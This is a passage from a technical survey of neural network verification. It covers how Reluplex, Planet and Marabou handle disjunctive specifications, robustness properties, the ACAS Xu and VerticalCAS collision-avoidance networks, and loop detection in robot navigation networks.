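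The six pairs with an "or" took much longer than the rest. Among the pairs that Reluplex solved, those with one query took 53 minutes on average and those with several took 20 hours. The number of queries explains only part of this gap, because each query still took at least four hours on average. The properties also differ in their networks and in the size of their input regions. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout on property 7 to its large input region and the particular network. Property 7 covers intruders in every direction, on every heading and at every distance up to 60,760 feet, while its "or" only doubles the number of queries.

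One of the simplest queries exposed a problem with a specification. Reluplex found counterexamples to property 2 on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour was judged acceptable after further analysis. The networks tend to repeat the previous advisory, and property 2 covers only networks whose previous advisory was not COC, so a low preference for COC was reasonable even with a distant intruder. More Boolean structure could perhaps have expressed this exception, but only if whoever wrote the property had already known about it.

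### Why property 8 needs three queries and not sixteen

Property 8 has the most complicated output condition of the ten. It applies to the network for a previous advisory of WL and a τ of 100 seconds. The intruder is behind and to the right, on nearly the same heading, and both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 feet per second. The network must advise either COC or WL.

Splitting this into two simpler claims, "COC always wins" and "WL always wins", and accepting the property if either is true would be too strict, because a correct network may advise COC in some of these encounters and WL in others. An "or" in a specification can't be split this way because the specification has to hold for every input. A query is only a search for some input that satisfies it, so its "or" can be split. An input that satisfies "P or Q" exists exactly when there is an input that satisfies P or an input that satisfies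 Q.

So the property has to be negated first. A counterexample is an input for which neither WL nor COC has the lowest score:

- COC < WL or WR < WL or SL < WL or SR < WL, and
- WL < COC or WR < COC or SL < COC or SR < COC.

Choosing one comparison from each line gives 4 × 4 = 16 conjunctive queries. Most of them are redundant:

- One case combines COC < WL with WL < COC, which is impossible.
- Three cases combine COC < WL with WR, SL or SR below COC. The advisory below COC is then below WL too.
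- Three cases combine WL < COC with WR, SL or SR below WL. Again, that advisory is below both.
- Six cases combine two different advisories, such as WR < WL and SL < COC. Whichever of WR and SL is lower must be below both WL and COC.
- Three cases have the same advisory on both lines: WR below both, SL below both, or SR below both.

Every possible case therefore implies one of the last three, so those three queries are enough. Reluplex found a counterexample after 116,697 case splits. Katz and colleagues report that simulations had already shown a discrepancy with the lookup table, that the counterexample confirmed it, and that retraining would address it.

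An automatic translation won't necessarily find this shortcut. *Vehicle* (2022), an early paper on the specification language of that name, describes the standard procedure. The compiler negates a "for every input" property and rewrites "if a then b else c" as "a implies b, and not-a implies c". It then converts the result to an "or" of conjunctions and makes each conjunction a separate query. Following this procedure literally for property 8 produces all sixteen queries, but the user never has to see them, and the impossible case takes almost no time to dismiss.

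By the same shortcut, a specification that restricts only which advisories may win needs one conjunctive query for each forbidden advisory in each input box. Properties 3 and 4 each forbid one advisory, property 7 forbids two, and property 8 forbids three. Property 6 forbids four over two boxes, so it needs eight queries. With five advisories, no specification of this kind needs more than four queries per box, however it is worded.

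A specification could instead depend on the complete ranking of the scores, for instance by requiring that a weak turn score better than a strong turn in the same direction. It would still need only a limited number of queries, because five scores have only 120 possible orders (ignoring ties) and each order is a conjunction of comparisons. So for these networks, comparisons between outputs can't produce enough cases to make native support for "or" indispensable. That many cases would require many separate thresholds, many input regions or constraints on hidden neurons.

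### Local robustness

Local robustness, which requires no expert knowledge of the application, follows the same rule with one permitted label. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) expresses its negation as a disjunction over all the other labels: the network assigns label 2, or label 3, and so on. A label must beat all the others to be assigned, but the query can omit most of these comparisons because robustness fails as soon as any label beats the correct one. A classifier with m labels therefore needs m − 1 conjunctive queries, each with a single comparison between outputs. This comes to nine for a network that reads handwritten digits and 999 for one with a thousand labels.

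One query is enough when the user cares about only one mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, or when there are only two labels. Planet's collision-detection benchmark is an example of the second case. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes it as 500 properties of a network with two outputs, which predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The properties come from a search for the largest region around each training example in which the prediction stays the same, and none of them needs an "or".

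Reluplex's robustness tests did need "or". Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary input points, using five values of the distance δ, from 0.01 to 0.1, at each point. The network was robust in 19 of these 25 tests, and Reluplex found a counterexample in the other six. The network has five advisories, so each test can be split into four conjunctive queries, one for each alternative advisory. Proving robustness requires all four queries to be unsatisfiable, so the 19 positive results take 76 runs. One satisfiable query is enough to disprove robustness, so a user who stops each test at the first counterexample would need between 82 and 100 runs in total. The 25 tests took about nine hours altogether, and the longest took four hours.

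The grid's 25 tests are also not independent. At three of the points the network is robust at δ = 0.1, so it must be robust at every smaller distance. At the other two it fails at 0.05 and is robust at 0.025, which settles the remaining distances. Seven well-chosen tests would have given the same 25 answers and saved much more work than native support for "or" could have here.

The follow-up paper also proposes a version of local robustness based on scores instead of labels. This version requires that no output change by ε or more when the input moves by up to δ. Like global robustness, it needs two conjunctive queries for each output, so ten for each input point on these five-output networks.

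A robustness query needs an "or" whenever the classifier has more than two labels. This "or" is always a flat list of alternatives, with one more entry for each additional label.

### Three ways to answer an "or"

A verifier can handle a disjunction by running separate queries, by keeping the "or" as a clause inside the solver, or by adding layers to the network. The small classifier from the first section can show how these methods compare. Its scores are A = h₁ + 3, B = h₂ and C = h₃ + 2, both inputs range from 0 to 4, and the query is "B ≥ A or C ≥ A".

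When the verifier checks B ≥ A and C ≥ A as separate queries, linear bounds refute the first immediately, and the second needs a split on h₃, as shown earlier. This takes four bound calculations: one for B, one for C before the split, and one for each half afterwards.

Early work with Reluplex used this method, and later work kept using it. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) still describes the constraints on inputs and outputs as typically restricted to conjunctions. *DNNV* (2021), which presents a framework for preparing properties for different verifiers, proves that any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities on inputs and outputs can be reduced to a set of simpler problems, and that the original property holds exactly when all of them do. *DNNV* then simplifies each problem further by attaching a small extra network with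 two outputs. A violation occurs only when the first output is less than or equal to the second, so even a verifier that can only compare two outputs can check for one.

Under DPLL(T), the "or" is a clause inside the solver. The SAT solver tries one half first and moves on to the other if the theory solver refutes it, keeping what it has learned. For example, h₁ is active everywhere in the box, so the solver can reuse that fact in either half. If a fact depends on B ≥ A, the solver must record that dependence before it can reuse the fact.

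**Extra layers.** The larger of two numbers a and b is b + ReLU(a − b), because the ReLU returns a − b when a is larger and 0 otherwise. So one new neuron, g = ReLU(B − C), turns the query into the single inequality C + g ≥ A. This query is conjunctive, and any verifier for ReLU networks can accept it.

If the verifier later splits on g, it recovers the original alternatives. When g is active, C + g equals B and the inequality becomes B ≥ A. When g is inactive, it becomes C ≥ A. This encoding moves the "or" from the specification into the network, where the verifier can already handle it.

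In this example the verifier doesn't even need to split on g. At first, the linear bounds say only that C + g − A is at most 2, which is looser than the bound of 1 for C − A alone. Splitting on h₃ still settles the query:

- If h₃ is active, then x₂ ≥ x₁, so B is 0 and g is inactive. C + g − A equals −2x₁ − 1, which is at most −1.
- If h₃ is inactive, B − C runs from −2 to 2, and the linear bound on g is (x₁ − x₂)/2. C + g − A is then at most −1 − x₁/2 − 3x₂/2, which is also at most −1.

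This takes three bound calculations instead of four, despite the looser initial bound. On a large network, it could take more or fewer, because the looser bound may lead to many extra splits, but a single search may avoid repeating the same work for every alternative.

In a strictly layered network, b has to pass through the new layer along with the ReLU, so Bunel and colleagues subtract a known lower bound from b, send the result through a second ReLU that is always active, and add the lower bound back afterwards. They needed this for Reluplex, which supported only ReLUs. Planet could split directly on a maximum, so a user who encoded an "or" as a maximum in the network would have had something close to a clause inside the solver.

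*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) tests whether y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃ without using a maximum. It adds the neurons ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃) and checks whether their sum is positive. Neither neuron's output can be negative, so the sum is positive exactly when at least one of the comparisons holds.

The Reluplex paper contains a construction of this kind, though not as advice to users. Its proof that verifying conjunctive queries is NP-complete turns logical formulas into networks. If three values are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − their sum) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. A single ReLU thus computes a three-way "or", and Katz and colleagues build entire formulas out of such pieces.

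All three treatments answer the same question. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, a complete verifier reaches the same verdict with each of them.

### What the separate runs cost

Separate runs are wasteful mainly because each run on the same input region must recompute which neurons the region alone forces to be active or inactive. This information matters a great deal to Reluplex. Katz and colleagues often observed that after Reluplex split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the resulting bounds fixed all the others as active or inactive.

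The follow-up paper suggests sharing such conclusions between runs and leaves this for future work. It warns that a neuron with a fixed phase in one region may behave differently in another. This isn't a problem for the alternatives of a single "or" over the outputs, because they all have the same input region. A verifier could compute the bounds for that region once and reuse them for each alternative. But a conclusion that depends on the output condition, such as a bound that Planet tightened by assuming C ≥ A, would be valid only for its own run.

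One advantage of separate runs is that different machines can do them at the same time. Katz and colleagues measured this with the score-based version of robustness. They tested one ACAS Xu network at five points with three values of ε, first sequentially and then on five machines, with the alternatives for each point checked in parallel. In the 12 of 15 tests that showed the network to be robust, the five machines were 3.1 to 4.6 times as fast. The hardest test went from 38,161 seconds to 9,145. The alternatives must have been fairly similar in difficulty, since otherwise most of the machines would have been idle until the slowest one finished.

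When a counterexample exists, the order of the runs can matter more than their number. In one of the three failed tests, the sequential search took 7,548 seconds and the parallel search took 785, which is nearly ten times faster with only five machines. The sequential search probably worked through harder alternatives before it reached the one with the counterexample. In the other two failed tests, both methods took the same time, 5 seconds in one and 17 in the other. Katz and colleagues propose starting with the inputs or regions where a violation is most likely, and the same approach would work for alternatives.

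### When splitting becomes impractical

The number of separate runs grows exponentially with the number of disjunctions joined by "and", because m disjunctions of k atoms each give kᵐ conjunctive queries. Two disjunctions of four atoms give the 16 cases of property 8, and ten such disjunctions would give 1,048,576.

A solver that keeps the disjunctions as clauses can do far better, because it chooses atoms one at a time. If it finds that an atom from the first clause conflicts with an atom from the second, it can rule out every combination that contains both. In the example with ten clauses, that eliminates 65,536 combinations. In property 8, the corresponding conflict, between COC < WL and WL < COC, eliminates only one of sixteen. The advantage of a native "or" therefore depends heavily on the number of clauses. Even with many clauses, the advantage isn't guaranteed, since a solver may in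 the worst case still have to visit an exponential number of combinations.

Rewriting the specification in a different form doesn't remove the problem. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading bound-propagation tool, recommends conjunctive normal form for specifications that mix "and" and "or". This form is an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of atoms. The negation of each clause is a conjunctive query, so each clause needs a separate query. A literal conversion of property 8 gives sixteen clauses. The shorter version has three, one each for WR, SL and SR, requiring COC or WL to score at least as low as that output.

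None of the early published queries discussed here had enough alternatives to make splitting an "or" into separate queries impractical. Property 8 expands the most, into sixteen cases, which can be reduced to three. Score-based robustness has ten alternatives, and property 6 needs eight queries. A classifier with thousands of labels would need thousands of robustness queries, but that number grows linearly with the labels, not exponentially. The number of cases does grow exponentially in the black-and-white image example from Marabou's documentation, but that example only demonstrates the syntax.

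The disjunctions inside the networks required far more splitting than those in the specifications. Dividing property 6 into eight queries equals three levels of two-way splits at the top of the search. Reluplex's search for property 6 reached 50 nested splits and made 548,496 splits in total. Over the five properties with an "or" that it solved, Reluplex made more than a million splits, or about 45,000 for each conjunctive query in the table.

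## Were the richer specifications tractable?

In 2017, whether a solver could answer a query depended less on the query's logical form than on the network and the size of the input region. SMT solvers that accepted any formula timed out on single comparisons. Reluplex and Planet could handle input regions with slanted sides, and one project cut a curved region into tens of thousands of pieces and checked them all in 11 hours. Queries about two copies of a network were much harder, and Reluplex could answer them only for networks with a few dozen neurons.

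### Solvers that accepted any formula

Researchers had applied general-purpose SMT solvers to neural networks before Reluplex, but only to tiny ones. According to Urban and Miné, Pulina and Tacchella developed the first such method and tested it on a network with three hidden neurons. The method approximated the neurons' smooth sigmoid activation function with linear pieces, adding more whenever the solver returned a false counterexample. Making the approximation ten times more precise made the encoding a hundred times larger. The same researchers later reached 20 hidden neurons. Ehlers also mentions work by Scheibler and colleagues on a controller for an inverted pendulum, where 26 nodes were already a challenge for a solver they had extended for the purpose. The specifications were simple too. Pulina and Tacchella checked only whether an output stayed within given bounds.

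ReLU networks looked more promising, because linear arithmetic can represent a ReLU exactly. For their comparison of solvers, Katz and colleagues encoded each ReLU as "if x ≥ 0 then y = x, else y = 0". An SMT solver handles this like any other Boolean structure, so 300 ReLUs give its SAT solver 300 choices, in addition to any that come from an "or" in the specification. They also tested Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For Gurobi, they encoded each ReLU with two 0-or-1 variables, one for each phase, and used a very large constant to switch off the constraints of the phase that wasn't selected.

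These are the results for the eight test queries on two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query:

| Solver | Type | Queries solved | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Z3 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 s and 37 s |
| MathSat | SMT | 2 | 34 min and 2 h 43 min |
| Gurobi | Mixed-integer | 3 | 1 s each |
| Reluplex | SMT with ReLU rules | 8 | 2 s to 93 s |

Each query needed only one atom. All eight were satisfiable, so the test measured how fast the solvers found an example, not whether they could prove a specification, which usually takes longer. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly when it needed no case splits and timed out whenever it needed them.

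Exact arithmetic put the SMT solvers at a disadvantage. They store numbers as fractions, whose numerators and denominators can become very large, and Katz and colleagues estimate that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. Reluplex used floating-point numbers. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations from the original ones if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct answers, so Reluplex gained some of its speed by giving up that guarantee. But arithmetic can't explain the whole gap, because Reluplex would have finished all eight queries within the time limit even if it had been a hundred times slower.

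Ehlers compared general solvers on the 500 conjunctive queries of his collision-detection benchmark, whose network had only 21 ReLUs and a layer of MaxPool nodes. With a limit of one hour per query, Yices and Gurobi were too slow for practical use, and Z3 was so much slower than Yices that Ehlers left it out of his graph.

He then gave Yices and Gurobi the linear approximation that Planet computes before its search, including the tightened bounds on every neuron. Both became much faster. Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was now slightly faster than Planet on most queries. The ranking of the three tools doesn't prove much, since Yices used exact arithmetic and Planet relied on a free linear-programming solver that was less optimised than Gurobi. Each solver's own speedup is better evidence, because only the added constraints changed. The general solvers had lacked good bounds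 on the neurons, and supplying them helped even Gurobi, which doesn't have an SMT architecture.

### Why "or" doesn't change the complexity class

Katz and colleagues' NP-completeness proof shows how a network can be hard to verify even when the query contains no "or". The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause. The clauses are joined by "and", and each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or".

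The proof turns the formula into a ReLU network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false:

- The network computes "not x" as 1 − x.
- For each clause, it uses the three-way "or" from the previous section, 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three values.
- The output adds up the results of all n clauses.

The network encodes every "or" in the formula, and the query is whether the network's output can equal n. This is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a verifier that answers the query has solved the 3-SAT problem.

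This works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, but a box also allows the values in between. If every input were ½, each clause would have a sum of 1½ and count as satisfied, so the query would succeed for every formula. To exclude such inputs, the proof requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε for a very small ε. As printed, this condition does not exclude ½, because the expression is 0 there. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 fixes the problem. For x between 0 and 1, this expression equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The fix adds one ReLU and one atom per input, and the query is still conjunctive, so the result still holds.

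The other half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP, because a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it and testing the query's atoms. The same check works if the query joins its atoms with any combination of "and", "or" and "not", or if it contains two copies of the network. These richer queries are therefore also in NP.

Using "or" in a specification can still make verification hard. A network that copies its inputs is trivial to analyse, but a user could make the problem NP-complete again by writing a 3-SAT formula into the query. Either the network or the specification can cause exponential difficulty, and the complexity class doesn't show which will do so on a particular query. In the early experiments, the difficulty nearly always came from the network.

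### Linear constraints between inputs

Planet's experiments with handwritten digits included a richer input region that was easier than a plain box. The network classified 95% of the test images correctly. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and 66 nodes that required a choice of phase (48 MaxPool nodes and 18 ReLUs). Ehlers ran two groups of queries. The first was a search for any image whose score for "2" exceeded all the other scores by a given margin. The second tested whether adding noise to an image of a 3 could make the network read it as a 4, with the pixels near the edge held fixed.

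| Query | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A "2" that wins by 20 | Found | 4 min 25 s |
| A "2" that wins by 30 | Found | 32 min 35 s |
| A "2" that wins by 35 | Timeout | 4 h |
| A "2" that wins by 50 | None exists | 4 min 41 s |
| 3 read as 4, each pixel within ±8% | None exists | 1 min 47 s |
| 3 read as 4, each pixel within ±12% | Timeout | 4 h |
| 3 read as 4, noise differs by at most 5% between neighbouring pixels | None exists | 9 min 2 s |

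All seven queries are conjunctive, and some pairs differ only in one number. The query with a margin of 30 took half an hour and the one with a margin of 35 timed out, while a margin of 50 was easy because the answer was clear.

The last query models stains on scanned paper, which have soft edges. It limits how much the noise can vary from one pixel to the next, but not how much each pixel can change. This takes roughly 2,000 linear inequalities joined by "and". Since the pixels near the edge stay fixed, the noise can grow by 5% of the intensity range with each step inwards and reach about half of that range at the centre. These changes are far larger than ±12%, yet Planet needed only nine minutes. Neighbouring pixels have to move together under the noise model, so their effects on the network probably cancel out to some extent, whereas in a box each pixel can move in whichever direction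 most favours a 4.

This is the best early example of a richer specification that users might want and a tool could check. It covers only one image and one wrong label, so it doesn't show how often a realistic noise model makes verification easier. It also doesn't use the SAT solver's ability to handle Boolean structure, because the inequalities go straight into Planet's linear program.

### Forty-two thousand regions

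The longest disjunction in the early applications of Reluplex came from VerticalCAS, a simplified aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) built it for *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, using nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network had six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, 270 in total, close to the size of the ACAS Xu networks.

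Julian and colleagues specified that the network should choose a "safeable" advisory whenever one exists. An advisory is safeable if the aircraft can follow it until the next advisory is due, one second later, and can still avoid the intruder by reversing or strengthening the manoeuvre at that point. This rule takes later decisions into account, but the researchers worked out its consequences beforehand as regions of the input space, so each query needed only one run of one network.

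These regions were nonlinear and not convex, because an aircraft that accelerates steadily follows a parabola. Reluplex couldn't accept them directly, so Julian and colleagues converted them in three steps:

1. They divided the aircraft's climb rate into 100 ranges and assumed the worst case within each.
2. They replaced the parabolas with straight segments, placed so that the unsafe region could only grow.
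3. They cut the result into slices, each with a lower and an upper limit on the time remaining and one straight line above and one below for the intruder's relative altitude.

Each slice became a separate conjunctive query to check whether a particular unsafe advisory could have the highest score there. The 65 permitted combinations of a previous and a new advisory averaged about 650 slices each, for a total of 42,032 queries. Reluplex solved them in 11 hours on nine threads, or about 8.5 seconds of computing time per query.

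The earlier properties needed at most eight queries per network, so this example is a much stronger test of splitting an "or" by hand. The splitting worked because the slices formed a flat list of alternatives, and the number of queries therefore grew only linearly. Small regions also help Reluplex, because tighter input bounds fix more ReLUs as always active or always inactive. Native support for "or" might have saved some repeated work, but it would have made little difference to which properties Julian and colleagues could check.

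Julian and colleagues found 3,957 counterexamples, some of which the specification itself caused. In some encounters, the region where climbing is unsafe meets the region where descending is unsafe at a single point. The specification requires the network to switch between the two advisories at exactly that point, which an approximation learned from data will almost never do. They proposed a weaker requirement that leaves out places where only one advisory is safeable. They ran another 143,048 queries to check whether the straight segments had distorted the results. For the network they tested, each level of detail produced the same 1,476 counterexamples. They could express the specification and get answers from the queries, but had difficulty deciding what the network should do.

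### Other ways to measure distance

A box limits the largest change in any one input. The L1 distance adds up the changes in all the inputs, which suits cases where an attacker may change a few pixels a lot. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) criticises Reluplex for being limited to very small networks and for supporting only the box distance, though it says an extension to L1 is possible.

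Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made this extension in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* to find the smallest change to an image that makes a network choose a particular wrong label. They started with an example found by a standard attack, then called Reluplex repeatedly to narrow the range containing the smallest distance until it was less than 0.001 wide. This proves that no attack can find a noticeably smaller change, which testing can't do.

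The network read handwritten digits and had only 24 neurons in each of its three layers. For L1, Carlini and colleagues used the identity |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, which let them leave Reluplex's code unchanged but added one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. The query then had about ten times as many ReLUs as the network. They tried ten images with nine wrong labels each, on an ordinary network and on one trained to resist attacks:

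| Network | Searches finished, box distance | Searches finished, L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Trained to resist attacks | 81 of 90 | 64 of 90 |

On the ordinary network, the richer L1 distance made most of the remaining searches fail. Carlini and colleagues explain that the extra ReLUs slow Reluplex down and that the L1 searches needed more steps because they started from larger distances.

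The extra ReLUs were avoidable, however. A search for an input within L1 distance r only needs an upper limit on the sum of the absolute changes. For each pixel xᵢ with original value cᵢ, one can add a variable tᵢ with tᵢ ≥ xᵢ − cᵢ and tᵢ ≥ cᵢ − xᵢ, then require the sum of all the tᵢ to be at most r. These are linear atoms joined by "and", which Reluplex supported from the beginning. The added inequalities would still have taken time to process, but none would have required a case split. The poor L1 results are therefore partly due to the chosen encoding and may exaggerate how hard the specification was.

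The searches that finished were useful. In the 35 cases where the search finished for both networks using the box distance, training against attacks raised the average smallest change needed to fool the network from 0.039 to 0.165, though it made the network easier to fool in seven of them. Carlini and colleagues couldn't explain why the network trained against attacks was also easier to verify. They checked whether fewer of its ReLUs changed phase between the original image and the adversarial one, and found no significant difference.

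*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) grouped inputs with the same correct label into clusters and used Reluplex to check whether the network gave that label throughout each cluster. For an ACAS Xu network, the clusters were balls in Euclidean distance, which Reluplex couldn't express because it involves squares. *DeepSafe* therefore checked the L1 ball with the same centre and radius, which lies entirely inside the Euclidean one. Any counterexample is then valid, but a proof covers only part of the cluster, about 5% of its volume in five dimensions.

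Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest clusters, with 12 hours for each and a separate query for every wrong label:

- In 18 clusters, Reluplex ruled out every wrong label.
- In nine, it ruled out some labels and timed out on the rest.
- In three, it timed out on all of them.
- In six, it found an input with a wrong label.

The system's developers then said that a valid counterexample should share the intruder's heading and both speeds with nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Gopinath and colleagues could add this requirement by fixing three of the five inputs, using only equations joined by "and". This eliminated the counterexamples in two of the six clusters. The experts accepted the other four as real errors, although they considered them minor borderline cases. A simple linear constraint was enough to express the experts' knowledge of the application and improve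 the specification.

For handwritten digits, Gopinath and colleagues checked ten clusters against nine wrong labels each, and Reluplex found adversarial examples for 88 of the 90 combinations. These results provide little evidence about whether Reluplex can prove robustness, because a search can stop at the first adversarial example it finds.

### Two copies of a network

Global robustness was the most ambitious specification that Reluplex's developers tried. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, explain why a system in operation might need it. A local proof covers only the surroundings of one known input, and local verification is too slow to repeat for each new input the system receives. Showing that a vehicle will avoid a collision over the next three seconds would even require proofs for inputs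 that don't exist yet. A global proof covers the whole input region in advance.

The second copy of the network makes the query harder to solve. For an ACAS Xu network, it raises the number of ReLUs from 300 to 600 and the number of possible phase combinations from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰.

Global robustness is also hard because it usually concerns a large input region. In a small region around one point, bounds fix many ReLUs in one phase, so Reluplex never has to split on them. More ReLUs can take either phase when the region is large. The timeout on property 7 of the ACAS Xu networks suggests that large regions cause trouble even with a single copy of the network.

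In their follow-up paper on robustness, Katz and colleagues report that Reluplex could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with "a few dozen nodes". They could write the richer global specification and considered its advantages clear, but Reluplex was too slow at checking it. They therefore recommended working for the time being on the score-based local version, which needs only one copy of the network.

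Wang and colleagues show what goes wrong when a verifier computes bounds for each copy separately. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1, and three ReLUs:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂/2)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁/2)
- y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

If each input may change by up to 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. With separate interval bounds, h₁, h₂ and y each lie between 0 and 1.5 in both copies of the network. These bounds allow the two outputs to differ by 1.5, which is 7.5 times the 0.2 limit. They are this loose because, after the first layer, they no longer reflect how close the two copies' inputs are.

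Wang and colleagues keep it by tracking the difference between the copies at every neuron. The weighted sum inside h₁ can change by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and a ReLU never makes a difference larger, so h₁ changes by at most 0.15. The same holds for h₂. The difference h₁ − h₂, and therefore y, changes by at most 0.3. A linear relaxation based on the same idea lowers this bound to 0.275.

Reluplex encoded global robustness using two copies of the network, connected only at the inputs and outputs. Its calculus also accepted linear atoms over hidden neurons, such as "h₁ in one copy exceeds h₁ in the other by at most 0.15". Users who programmed their queries could have added such facts as extra constraints, but they would have had to derive them themselves.

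Wang and colleagues report that exact methods, including Reluplex, couldn't certify networks with more than 64 neurons within a day. Their own method certified networks with more than 5,000 neurons in five hours. It computes an upper limit on how much the output can change, so its guarantees are valid, but it may fail to prove a true specification. The progress came from accepting approximate answers and computing better bounds, not from a more expressive input language.

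Some versions of global robustness have remained difficult to verify. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) considers a version that takes the network's confidence into account. It reports that earlier verifiers for this version, which relied on specialised satisfiability solvers, were limited to "at most tens of neurons", while tools for local robustness handle thousands. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also describes global robustness as an open challenge, and combines approximation with branch and bound to address it.

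## What did later users of Marabou verify?

Most later users of Marabou needed its ability to handle queries about several copies of one network, hidden neurons, or two different networks joined together. Most of their queries were conjunctions or short lists of conjunctions. The main exception is work on a job scheduler for computing clusters, where the researchers had to handle an "or" at every step of a schedule.

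Wu and colleagues list a selection of applications in their description of Marabou 2.0. Eight involve questions about a network's behaviour, and the others concern proof certificates, networks with low-precision arithmetic, and the Vehicle language.

| Application | Question for the verifier | What the query has to connect |
|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | Can the robot turn on the spot forever? | Several copies of one network |
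| Activation patterns | Do all inputs with this pattern get the same label? | Hidden neurons and outputs |
| Job scheduling | Can a user gain by exaggerating a job's size? | Inputs with each other, and outputs through "or" |
| Haze and brightness | Does the label survive any amount of haze? | Inputs with each other |
| Generated images | Does the label survive a simulated change of weather? | Two different networks |
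| Explanations | Do these few pixels alone settle the label? | Nothing beyond a box and the outputs |
| Repair | What is the smallest change that corrects this mistake? | Weights and outputs, for a fixed input |
| Pruning | Can the network lose these neurons and keep its behaviour? | The network before and after |

### Loops in robot navigation

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues checked 780 networks that steer a small wheeled robot towards a target without a map. Each network has nine inputs: seven distance readings from laser sensors spaced 30 degrees apart, the direction of the target, and its distance. It has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each, and it outputs scores for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The robot takes the action with the highest score, and a turn rotates it 30 degrees on the spot. All 780 had a success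 rate of at least 96% in training, so training results gave little reason to prefer one over another.

One way to fail is to turn right, then left, then right again, without ever moving. Finding such a loop takes two copies of the network, one for each turn. Call the sensor readings s₁ to s₇ from left to right, the direction of the target a, its distance d, and the three scores F, L and R. Primes mark the second step, and N is the network. The query looks for values that satisfy all of these constraints:

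- (F, L, R) = N(s₁, …, s₇, a, d) and (F′, L′, R′) = N(s₁′, …, s₇′, a′, d′)
- All sensor readings and both distances lie between 0.2 and 1, and a and a′ lie between 0 and 1
- s₁′ = s₂, s₂′ = s₃, and so on up to s₆′ = s₇
- d′ = d, and a′ = a ± 1/12, where the direction of the turn determines the sign
- R > F and R > L
- L′ > F′ and L′ > R′

The third line describes how the view changes when the robot turns right by 30 degrees. Every obstacle moves one sensor to the left, so only s₇′ is a new reading. (In the paper's appendix, this line has both readings at the same time step, but the main text describes the shift.) After the left turn, the robot faces its original direction and receives its original inputs. Because the network is deterministic, the robot repeats the two turns forever.

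The query is just a conjunction of linear atoms over two copies of a network. The equation for a′ misses one case, in which the turn carries the target past the point where the scale jumps from 1 back to 0. A second conjunctive query, with a difference of 11/12 in the other direction, would cover it.

The robot can also turn in a full circle, which takes twelve copies of the network, all choosing left or all choosing right. The two full circles and the back-and-forth loop are the only loops possible on the spot. Suppose the robot has just turned right. If it now turns left, it is back where it chose to turn right, so it turns right again and keeps alternating. If it never turns left, it goes all the way round. A complete search therefore needs to cover only these three loops, rather than all 4,096 sequences of twelve left or right turns. Similar reasoning removes most of the alternatives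 in property 8 of the aircraft networks.

Amir and colleagues trained 260 networks with each of three standard algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and gave Marabou 12 hours per query. The table combines the results for left and right circles, so its last three columns cover 520 queries per algorithm.

| Algorithm | Back-and-forth loop found | Back-and-forth loop ruled out | Full circle found | Full circle ruled out | Full circle, no answer |
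|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 0 | 112 | 138 | 270 |
| Reinforce | 145 | 115 | 125 | 282 | 113 |
| PPO | 214 | 45 | 56 | 396 | 68 |

The two-copy queries usually took minutes. Each had 64 ReLUs in total, about as many as the two-copy queries that Reluplex could handle in 2017. The twelve-copy queries each had 384 ReLUs, more than an ACAS Xu network, and usually took hours. Marabou left 451 of these 1,560 queries unanswered, nearly all because it reached the time limit.

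Much simpler queries ruled out 752 of the 780 networks. Amir and colleagues used them to check whether the robot would drive into an obstacle straight ahead or slightly to one side when it had room to turn. Each query needed only one copy of the network and a box of inputs, and usually finished within seconds. The loop queries then eliminated 26 of the remaining 28 networks. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that the rejected networks misbehaved.

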